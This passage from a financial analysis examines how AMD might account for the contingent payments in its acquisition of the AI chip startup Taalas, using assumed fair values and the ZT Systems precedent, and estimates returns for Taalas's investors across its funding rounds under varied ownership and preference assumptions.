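AMD first has to decide whether Taalas counts as a business. If nearly all of a company's value lies in a single asset or a group of similar assets, the rules treat the deal as a purchase of assets, and the buyer generally leaves contingent cash payments out of the price until they become probable. AMD will probably treat Taalas as a business because it has a team of engineers and a working chip, though nearly all of its value might lie in its one main technology. The rest of this section assumes that AMD treats it as a business.

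AMD then has to separate the purchase price from pay. A payment that someone automatically forfeits by leaving the company is pay, even if the contract calls it part of the price. AMD would leave it out of the purchase price and record it as an expense over the period the person has to work. If $300 million of the contingent payments went to engineers who had to stay for two years, AMD would record an expense of about $150 million a year, and the most it could add to the purchase price for contingent payments would fall to $1.1 billion.

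AMD then values what it gave the sellers as of the closing date. Cash counts at face value and shares at their market price. Contingent payments count at fair value, an estimate of what they are worth on that date. In principle, this is what AMD would have to pay another company to take over the obligation, so the estimate should reflect how an informed outsider would judge the odds of payment. AMD's own legal and banking costs are not part of the price. For its 2025 purchase of ZT Systems, AMD recorded $47 million of such costs as an expense.

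AMD must also classify each contingent payment as a liability or as equity. A promise of cash is a liability. A promise of shares worth a set number of dollars is normally a liability too, because AMD owes a fixed sum and pays it in shares. A promise of a fixed number of shares can be equity if it passes further tests, because the sellers gain or lose along with AMD's other shareholders.

Whether the contingent payments are classified as a liability or as equity matters most after closing. AMD has to revalue a liability every quarter until it pays or the obligation lapses, and each change raises or lowers its profit. It does not revalue payments classified as equity.

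Finally, AMD divides the price among the things it bought. Taalas's finished technology becomes an asset that AMD writes off over its useful life. Unfinished chips would probably count as in-process research and development, which a company does not start writing off until the work is complete. Any part of the price that AMD cannot assign to a particular asset becomes goodwill, so a higher estimate for the contingent payments means more goodwill.

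AMD has up to a year to correct its first estimates, but only for facts that already existed on the closing date. If a Taalas chip passes an important test six months later, that is a new event, and any resulting change in a liability for contingent payments affects AMD's profit.

### An assumed fair value

AMD has not published a fair value for the Taalas payments, so this example assumes that AMD will owe either the full $1.4 billion in cash or nothing three years after closing, with a 50% chance of payment. It also assumes a discount rate of 12% a year, which converts future money into today's money.

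- Average payment: 50% × $1.4 billion = $700 million
- Value at closing: $700 million ÷ 1.12³ = about $498 million

Adding this to the fixed part gives a purchase price of about $2.0 billion, or $900 million less than the headline price. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of payment adds about $100 million to the purchase price.

| Assumed chance of payment | Fair value of the contingent payments | Purchase price in the accounts |
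|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1.5 billion |
| 25% | $249 million | $1.75 billion |
| 50% | $498 million | $2.0 billion |
| 75% | $747 million | $2.25 billion |
| 100% | $996 million | $2.5 billion |

In the last row, the $1.4 billion is certain to be paid but adds only about $1.0 billion to the price, because the calculation discounts it at 12% a year for three years. A valuer would use a much lower rate for a certain payment, and the result would be closer to $1.4 billion.

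A rate of 12% may also be too high for a technical milestone. The 50% chance already accounts for the risk that the chip fails, so raising the discount rate for that risk would count it twice. The rate still has to cover the delay before payment, the small risk that AMD cannot pay, and any link between the payment and the wider economy. Whether a chip passes a test has little to do with the economy, so a rate near AMD's cost of borrowing might be more suitable. AMD borrowed $1.5 billion in March 2025 at rates between 4.2% and 4.3%. At 5%, a 50% chance of payment would be worth about $605 million. A revenue target should have a higher rate, because demand for AI chips could fall in a recession.

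The form of payment also affects the purchase price. AMD pays no dividend, so the right to receive one of its shares in three years is worth roughly as much as a share today. If AMD owed a fixed number of shares worth $1.4 billion at closing, a 50% chance of receiving them would be worth about $700 million, and the purchase price would be $2.2 billion.

### The effect on AMD's profit

If the contingent payments are a liability, AMD will record a loss on them when Taalas succeeds and a gain when it fails. The next table continues the example with a 50% chance of payment and assumes the odds do not change until the result is known at the end of the third year.

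| Time | Liability | Effect on profit before tax |
|---|---|---|
| Closing | $498 million | None |
| After one year | $558 million | $60 million charge |
| After two years | $625 million | $67 million charge |
| After three years, just before the result | $700 million | $75 million charge |
| Result: AMD owes the money | $1.4 billion | $700 million charge |
| Result: AMD owes nothing | $0 | $700 million gain |

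AMD records a charge each year because the payment date is getting closer. Over the three years, it records charges of $902 million if it has to pay and a net gain of $498 million if it does not. The purchase price in its accounts stays at $2.0 billion either way, although AMD will have paid $2.9 billion in the first case and $1.5 billion in the second.

In practice the chance of payment would change over time. If successful chip tests raised it to 80% after one year, the liability would rise to $893 million and the charge for that year would be $395 million instead of $60 million. AMD could afford this, but investors would notice it. AMD's profit for the third quarter of 2026 was $2.428 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Advanced Micro Devices Inc. Announces Advance In Q3 Profit* (2026), so a $700 million charge in a single quarter would equal 29% of that profit.

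A gain on a missed condition would not necessarily increase AMD's overall profit. If the chips for larger models failed, AMD might have to write down the unfinished technology it had recorded as an asset, which would offset some of the gain. It would be less likely to write down the goodwill, because it tests goodwill for each of its three main divisions as a whole, as it explained in its *Form 10-K/A* (2026), a corrected version of part of its annual report. Taalas would probably join the data centre division, which had revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so a setback at Taalas could easily be too small to cause a goodwill write-down.

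If AMD classed the contingent payments as equity, it would not record these later gains or losses. Its profit would be the same whether or not it had to issue the shares.

### The ZT Systems precedent

AMD applied the same rules to ZT Systems. At closing in March 2025, the terms were $3.375 billion in cash and 8,335,849 AMD shares, plus up to $300 million in cash and 740,961 shares that depended on certain conditions. In its report for the September 2025 quarter, AMD recorded the price as follows:

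| Part of the price | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash paid at closing | $3,188 million |
| 8,335,849 shares at $103.22 each | $860 million |
| Contingent payments at fair value | $361 million |
| Total | $4,409 million |

The cash was $187 million less than the stated terms, probably because of the usual adjustments for cash, debt and working capital.

AMD recorded the contingent payments at $361 million, about 96% of the most it could owe at a share price of $103.22. At that price, the 740,961 shares were worth about $76 million, which brought the maximum, including the cash, to about $376 million. AMD described the recorded figure as the value of the cash and shares "assuming the contingencies are fully met", so the small discount probably reflects the delay before payment more than any doubt about whether the contingencies will be met.

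AMD classed the whole obligation, including the shares, as a liability, even though the number of shares was fixed. It calculated the present value of the cash and stock using a Monte Carlo simulation for the share price, which generates many random future prices and averages the results.

By 27 September 2025 the liability had grown by $52 million to $413 million. AMD did not explain the increase, but most of it must have come from the shares, because the cash part was already within about $16 million of its $300 million maximum. AMD's share price had risen to $143.81 by 27 June, which alone added about $30 million to the value of the 740,961 shares. The charge therefore came mainly from the rise in AMD's share price, not from anything that happened at ZT. The same could happen with Taalas, on a larger scale, if AMD owes part of the $1.4 billion as a fixed number of shares and classes it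 as a liability.

AMD recorded the $52 million under discontinued operations, a separate line for businesses it is selling, because it was about to sell ZT's manufacturing arm. AMD plans to keep Taalas, so changes in any liability for the Taalas contingent payments would normally affect profit from continuing operations.

AMD settled the ZT payments in full in October 2025. Its later reports still list $361 million as the contingent part of the price, although the liability had already reached $413 million, because changes in the liability after closing do not alter the purchase price. Corrections to the value of the acquired net assets do not alter it either. AMD later reduced its estimate of ZT's net assets by $218 million and raised goodwill from $208 million to $426 million, leaving the purchase price at $4,409 million.

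The recorded price was also about $490 million below the $4.9 billion that CRN's *AMD Paid $36M On Smaller Acquisitions This Year To Boost Its Data Center Business* gave for the ZT deal. The main reason appears to be AMD's share price. Subtracting $3.675 billion of fixed and contingent cash from the $4.9 billion leaves $1.225 billion for about 9.08 million shares, or $135 each. At the closing price of $103.22, those shares were worth $288 million less. The cash adjustments account for $187 million of the gap, and the discount on the contingent payments for only about $15 million.

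For Taalas, the discount on the contingent payments is likely to be the main difference, because they make up almost half of the headline price. In the assumed example, their fair value is 25% of Taalas's $2.0 billion purchase price, about three times the 8% share for ZT. AMD's estimate of the chance of payment had little effect on the ZT price, but raising it from 25% to 75% for Taalas would add about $500 million to the purchase price.

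### What to look for in AMD's next reports

AMD should first report its purchase accounting for Taalas in its annual report for 2026, because its financial year ends on 26 December, 39 days after closing. AMD filed its previous annual report on 4 February, so it will probably file this one in early February 2027. The legal deadline is 24 February, 60 days after the year ends.

The first place to look is the note on acquisitions, where AMD may give a fair value for the contingent payments, as it did for ZT. Dividing that value by $1.4 billion would give a rough idea of how likely AMD thinks payment is, but it would understate that likelihood because the fair value is also discounted for the time until payment.

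Other parts of the accounts would show how AMD has classed the payments:

| Class | Where it should appear | What follows in later quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | "Contingent consideration liability" in the table of items at fair value and in the non-cash items below the cash flow statement | Gains or losses as the estimate changes |
| Equity | Additional paid-in capital, part of stockholders' equity | No revaluation |
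| Pay | Stock-based compensation if AMD pays in shares, or "acquisition-related and other costs" if it pays in cash | An expense until the required period of work ends |

If AMD records the contingent payments as a liability, their place on the balance sheet would also suggest when they are due. AMD put the ZT obligation in accrued liabilities, which are due within a year. An obligation due in 2028 would belong in other long-term liabilities, which totaled $1,458 million in June 2026. A $498 million liability for Taalas would raise that total by about a third.

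Any contingent payments that AMD records as pay will be harder to spot in its accounts, because its stock-based compensation was $990 million in the first half of 2026 and the annual report will cover less than six weeks of work by Taalas's staff under AMD. In the example of $300 million for two years' service, AMD would record only about $16 million by 26 December. The report for the first quarter of 2027, due by early May, will be the first to include a full quarter of this expense.

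AMD might not list Taalas separately. Companies can combine purchases that are each too small to be material, and AMD's June 2026 report gave no details of several smaller purchases. AMD might group Taalas with World Labs, the larger company it bought in the same quarter. If it does, a new liability for contingent cash would more likely belong to Taalas, because AMD was to pay for World Labs entirely in stock, according to Telecompaper.

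The auditor's report for 2026 could also discuss the valuation of Taalas. US auditors must describe any material part of the accounts that was especially difficult to judge. In AMD's *Form 10-K* for 2025, Ernst & Young named only the value of inventory. If it adds the Taalas purchase for 2026, it will have to explain why the valuation was difficult and how it tested AMD's assumptions.

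## What investors put in and what they may get back

Taalas's investors put in about $219 million, and the fixed part of AMD's price is almost seven times that. But they have to share it with Taalas's founders and staff, and the size of their holding is not public. If they owned between 40% and 60% of the company, they would get back about 2.7 to 4.1 times their money from the fixed part alone, and 5.3 to 7.9 times if AMD made all the contingent payments. Individual investors could do much better or worse, depending mainly on when they invested.

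### The funding rounds

Taalas announced its first funding on 5 March 2024. It had raised $50 million over two rounds led by Pierre Lamond and the venture capital firm Quiet Capital, according to FinSMEs. Lamond is a venture capitalist who has worked in chips since the 1960s, when he was at Fairchild Semiconductor and National Semiconductor (SiliconANGLE, *Taalas raises $50M to develop chips optimized for specific AI models*, 2024). He was later a partner at the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital, Khosla Ventures and Eclipse Ventures (Hemmadi, *Toronto’s Taalas raises US$169M for faster AI chips*, 2026).

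In its second announcement, on 19 February 2026, Taalas said it had raised another $169 million. Cherney reported for Reuters that day that the total was $219 million and that the investors included Quiet Capital, Lamond and the American fund manager Fidelity. He did not say how much each had contributed, so it is unclear whether Quiet Capital and Lamond invested again after 2024.

| Announced | Amount | Investors named |
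|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2024 (two rounds) | $50 million | Pierre Lamond and Quiet Capital, as leaders |
| 19 February 2026 | $169 million | None for this money alone; Quiet Capital, Fidelity and Lamond for the total |
| Total | $219 million | |

Taalas had spent little of this money by February 2026. Its chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, said in a statement quoted by Converge Digest that 24 people had built the first product for $30 million. If the company had spent nothing else and had received all the new money, it still had about $189 million.

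In March 2024 Taalas expected to have a chip with early customers in the first quarter of 2025, but it didn't present its first product, the HC1, until February 2026, so early investors waited about a year longer than they had expected to see a working chip.

None of the three named investors appears to have said publicly how much of Taalas they owned or what they expect to earn. Lamond commented on the company in a 2024 press release, available from Design & Reuse as *Taalas emerges from stealth with $50 million in funding*. He called chipmaking "a difficult and risky endeavour" and praised the founders' record, but gave no figures.

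### What one Fidelity fund paid

Fidelity is the only one of the three with public figures, because its mutual funds have to publish their holdings. The *Consolidated Quarterly Holdings Report* (2026) for one of these funds, the Growth Company K6 Fund, lists three Taalas investments. One is a set of warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price.

| Investment | Date bought | Cost | Value on 28 February 2026 |
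|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 Series B preferred shares | 19 February 2025 | $1,647,402 | $2,209,800 |
| Preferred securities paying 0% | 23 December 2025 | $2,520,461 | $2,507,859 |
| 508,939 warrants | 23 December 2025 | $508,939 | $615,816 |
| Total | | $4,676,802 | $5,333,475 |

The dates suggest that the $169 million was not a single round in February 2026. ServerNews' *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-ускорителей Taalas* (2026) counted three rounds in all and dated the last to that month. But this fund bought Series B shares a full year earlier, between the two announcements. Since $50 million and $169 million already add up to the whole $219 million, the Series B money was probably part of the $169 million. (The other possibility is that Fidelity bought the shares from an existing shareholder, in which case Taalas received nothing.)

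The Fidelity fund paid $54.91 for each Series B share and valued it at $73.66 a year later, a rise of 34%. The second figure is Fidelity's own estimate, since the shares had no market price. Readers can't calculate a valuation for Taalas from these figures because the company has not published its number of shares. Taalas also does not appear to have announced a valuation at any of its funding rounds.

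The preferred securities from the December investment are harder to interpret. They pay no interest and have no repayment date, and Fidelity lists them separately from its convertible preferred stock. Fidelity's *États financiers semestriels*, the accounts of a Canadian fund, list a small Taalas holding at the end of 2025 as a bond paying 3.79% and due in 2149. This bond may be the December investment under another label.

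The fund's return depends on whether these securities convert into Taalas shares. If they do, their holders share in the sale price. If they only repay the original amount, the fund gets back $2.5 million on them, and any profit has to come from the warrants. The warrants would then need to be worth about seven times their cost for the fund to double the money it invested in December.

The fund's $4.7 million is about 2% of what Taalas raised and about 0.02% of the fund's $23 billion in assets. Other Fidelity funds may have invested too. This fund also held AMD shares worth $64.6 million, about 12 times its stake in Taalas.

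### From the sale price to a gross multiple

The quickest calculation divides the sale price by the money raised:

- Fixed part: $1.5 billion ÷ $219 million = about 6.8
- Headline price: $2.9 billion ÷ $219 million = about 13.2

Because AMD rounded its figures, the first ratio could be anywhere from 6.4 to 7.3. Neither ratio is the investors' return, because the founders own part of Taalas and staff usually receive shares or options as well. The second ratio also includes the contingent payments, some of which may go only to employees who stay.

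A better measure is the gross multiple, which is the money investors receive divided by the money they put in, before fund fees and taxes. Calculating it requires an estimate of how much of Taalas the investors owned.

Each time a startup sells new shares, its existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of the company. In a typical round, it might sell 20% of the company. The founders and staff would then own 80% after one round, 64% after two and 51% after three, when the investors would own 49%. A fourth round would raise the investors' share to 59%. If the startup instead sold 15% in each of three rounds, the investors would own 39%. It is therefore reasonable to assume that Taalas's investors together held 40% to 60%, but the true figure could fall outside that range.

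| Assumed investor holding | Investors' share of the fixed part | Gross multiple, fixed part only | Investors' share of the headline price | Gross multiple, headline price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $600 million | 2.7 | $1.16 billion | 5.3 |
| 60% | $900 million | 4.1 | $1.74 billion | 7.9 |

The last column assumes that AMD makes every contingent payment and that all holders share the money in proportion to their stakes. If $300 million of the contingent payments went only to engineers who stayed, the investors' maximum would fall to 4.7 times their money with a 40% holding, or 7.1 times with 60%. If all the contingent payments went to staff, the investors would share only in the fixed part.

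Full payment is also unlikely if Taalas's earnout is like most others. SRS Acquiom found an average payout of 21%, and at that rate the multiples would be about 3.3 and 4.9.

A venture capital fund's own investors receive less than the gross multiple, because the fund's managers typically keep about a fifth of the profit and charge annual fees. The managers' share of the profit would reduce a gross multiple of 4.1 to about 3.5, and the fees would reduce it somewhat further. Mutual funds such as Fidelity's normally charge an annual fee but take no share of the profit.

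### Early and late investors

The multiples given so far are averages, and early investors almost certainly did better than late ones. In 2024 Taalas had no chip, and investors could buy a large part of it for $50 million. By early 2026 it had a working chip, so new investors probably paid much more per share.

A late investor's multiple depends on the post-money valuation at which they invested, which is the value of the whole company including the new money. If Taalas issued no more shares afterwards, the multiple is the sale price divided by that valuation.

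Taalas did not disclose a valuation in February 2026, so the next table uses assumed valuations of $1 billion and $2 billion, with the whole $169 million buying ordinary shares. The late investors would then own 16.9% of Taalas at $1 billion or about 8.5% at $2 billion. The early investors would own the rest of the investors' combined 40% or 60% stake.

| Assumed valuation | AMD pays | Late investors' multiple | Early investors' multiple if all investors own 40% | Early investors' multiple if all investors own 60% |
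|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1.5 billion | 1.5 | 6.9 | 12.9 |
| $1 billion | $2.9 billion | 2.9 | 13.4 | 25.0 |
| $2 billion | $1.5 billion | 0.75 | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| $2 billion | $2.9 billion | 1.45 | 18.3 | 29.9 |

The early investors get back at least 6.9 times their money in every row. The late investors get back between three quarters of their money and almost three times it. They profit from the fixed part alone only if the valuation was below $1.5 billion.

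A $2 billion valuation seems less likely than a $1 billion one. Investors often have a right to vote on a sale, and those who had just invested at a $2 billion valuation would have had good reason to resist a fixed price of $1.5 billion six months later. They might still have agreed if they expected to receive the contingent payments, or if their shares entitled them to be repaid before other shareholders.

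The table also understates the returns of investors who bought Series B shares in February 2025, because they probably paid less than later investors. If Fidelity's estimate of $73.66 a share matched a valuation of $1 billion, an investor who paid $54.91 would get back about 2.0 times their money from the fixed part and 3.9 times from the headline price. At a valuation of $2 billion, they would roughly break even on the fixed part and get back 1.9 times their money from the headline price.

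### Liquidation preference

Startup investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry a liquidation preference. This is the right to take a set amount from a sale, normally what they paid, before ordinary shareholders receive anything. In the most common version, the investor either takes that amount or converts to ordinary shares, which receive a proportional part of the price. Fidelity classed its Series B shares in Taalas as convertible preferred stock, which fits this pattern, but the terms of the company's shares are not public.

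AMD's fixed payment would cover every investor's liquidation preference. If each investor had the right to take back what they paid, the total would be $219 million, or 15% of the fixed payment. Investors who bought at a low valuation, as the early ones did, would convert to common shares instead, because that pays more.

The preference matters to anyone who invested at a valuation above the fixed part of the sale price. At an assumed valuation of $2 billion, the late investors' proportional share of the fixed part would be $127 million, $42 million less than they paid. They would use the preference to get back their full $169 million, raising their multiple from 0.75 to 1.0. The extra $42 million would come from everyone else, whose payments would fall by about 3%. If investors together held 40% of the company, the early investors' multiple would fall from 9.5 to 9.2.

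The contingent payments complicate this choice. At closing, the late investors would do better to take back their $169 million. If AMD later paid the full $2.9 billion, they would do better to have converted, because their share would be $245 million. Many startup charters deal with this by dividing the first payment as if it were the only one, then recalculating each time more money is paid.

Under that method, the late investors would take $169 million at closing and nothing more until AMD had paid $2 billion in total, when their proportional share would reach $169 million. The other holders would receive all of the first $500 million of contingent payments. The late investors would then receive about 8.5% of the remaining $900 million, or $76 million, for a total of $245 million, the same as if they had converted at the start.

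Some investors negotiate a stronger, less common right called a participating preference, which lets them take their money back and then also share in the rest. Late investors who had this right and bought in at a valuation of $1 billion would receive $169 million of the fixed part of the price plus 16.9% of the remaining $1.33 billion, for a total of $394 million. That is 2.3 times their money instead of 1.5. The founders, staff and early investors would receive less as a result.

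### Delay, money held back and AMD's shares

A gross multiple doesn't show how long the money was invested. Early investors who made 6.9 times their money between March 2024 and November 2026 earned about 105% a year. Late investors who made 1.5 times theirs between February and November 2026 earned about 73% a year, so the two groups' annual returns were much closer than their multiples. Late investors who put their money in before the February announcement earned less per year for the same multiple.

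At the 12% discount rate assumed earlier, the full $1.4 billion of contingent payments would be worth about $1.1 billion at closing if AMD paid it two years later. Using that value, the investors' maximum return would fall from 5.3 to 4.8 times what they put in if they held 40% of Taalas, and from 7.9 to 7.2 times if they held 60%.

Other terms could change what investors receive from the fixed part. The table compares three examples, each with assumed figures.

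| Example | Multiple with a 40% holding | Multiple with a 60% holding |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed part with no changes | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| AMD holds back 10% and never releases it | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Half is in AMD stock, which falls 30% before investors sell | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| AMD pays an extra $150 million for cash left in Taalas | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Losing the whole holdback would be unusual. If AMD eventually released all of it, the investors' multiple would be unchanged, but they would receive that money later.

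The last row is plausible because Taalas had so much unspent money in February. It probably spent some of that money over the next nine months developing its second chip, the HC2. If $150 million was left at closing and the contract paid the sellers for it on top of the price, that payment would exactly offset the loss of a 10% holdback.

Any investor who receives stock still bears the risk of changes in AMD's share price after closing. US rules generally make investors wait six months before selling shares bought in a private sale, unless the company registers the shares for resale. AMD's share price can move a long way in that time. Fidelity valued its AMD shares at about $200 each at the end of February 2026, and the World Labs closing implied a price of $534 in November. A 30% fall from $534 would take the price to about $374, still far above its February level. Investors who kept their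 shares would gain just as much from a 30% rise.

Fidelity's later reports may give an outside estimate of what the contingent payments are worth. When a buyer still owes money for a company that a fund used to own, the fund can list its claim as a "right" and estimate its value. The February report lists three such rights in Celestial AI, a chip startup that the American chip company Marvell bought, with a combined value of about $2.3 million. If the K6 fund lists a similar right for Taalas, the listed value would reflect how much Fidelity expects AMD to pay and when.
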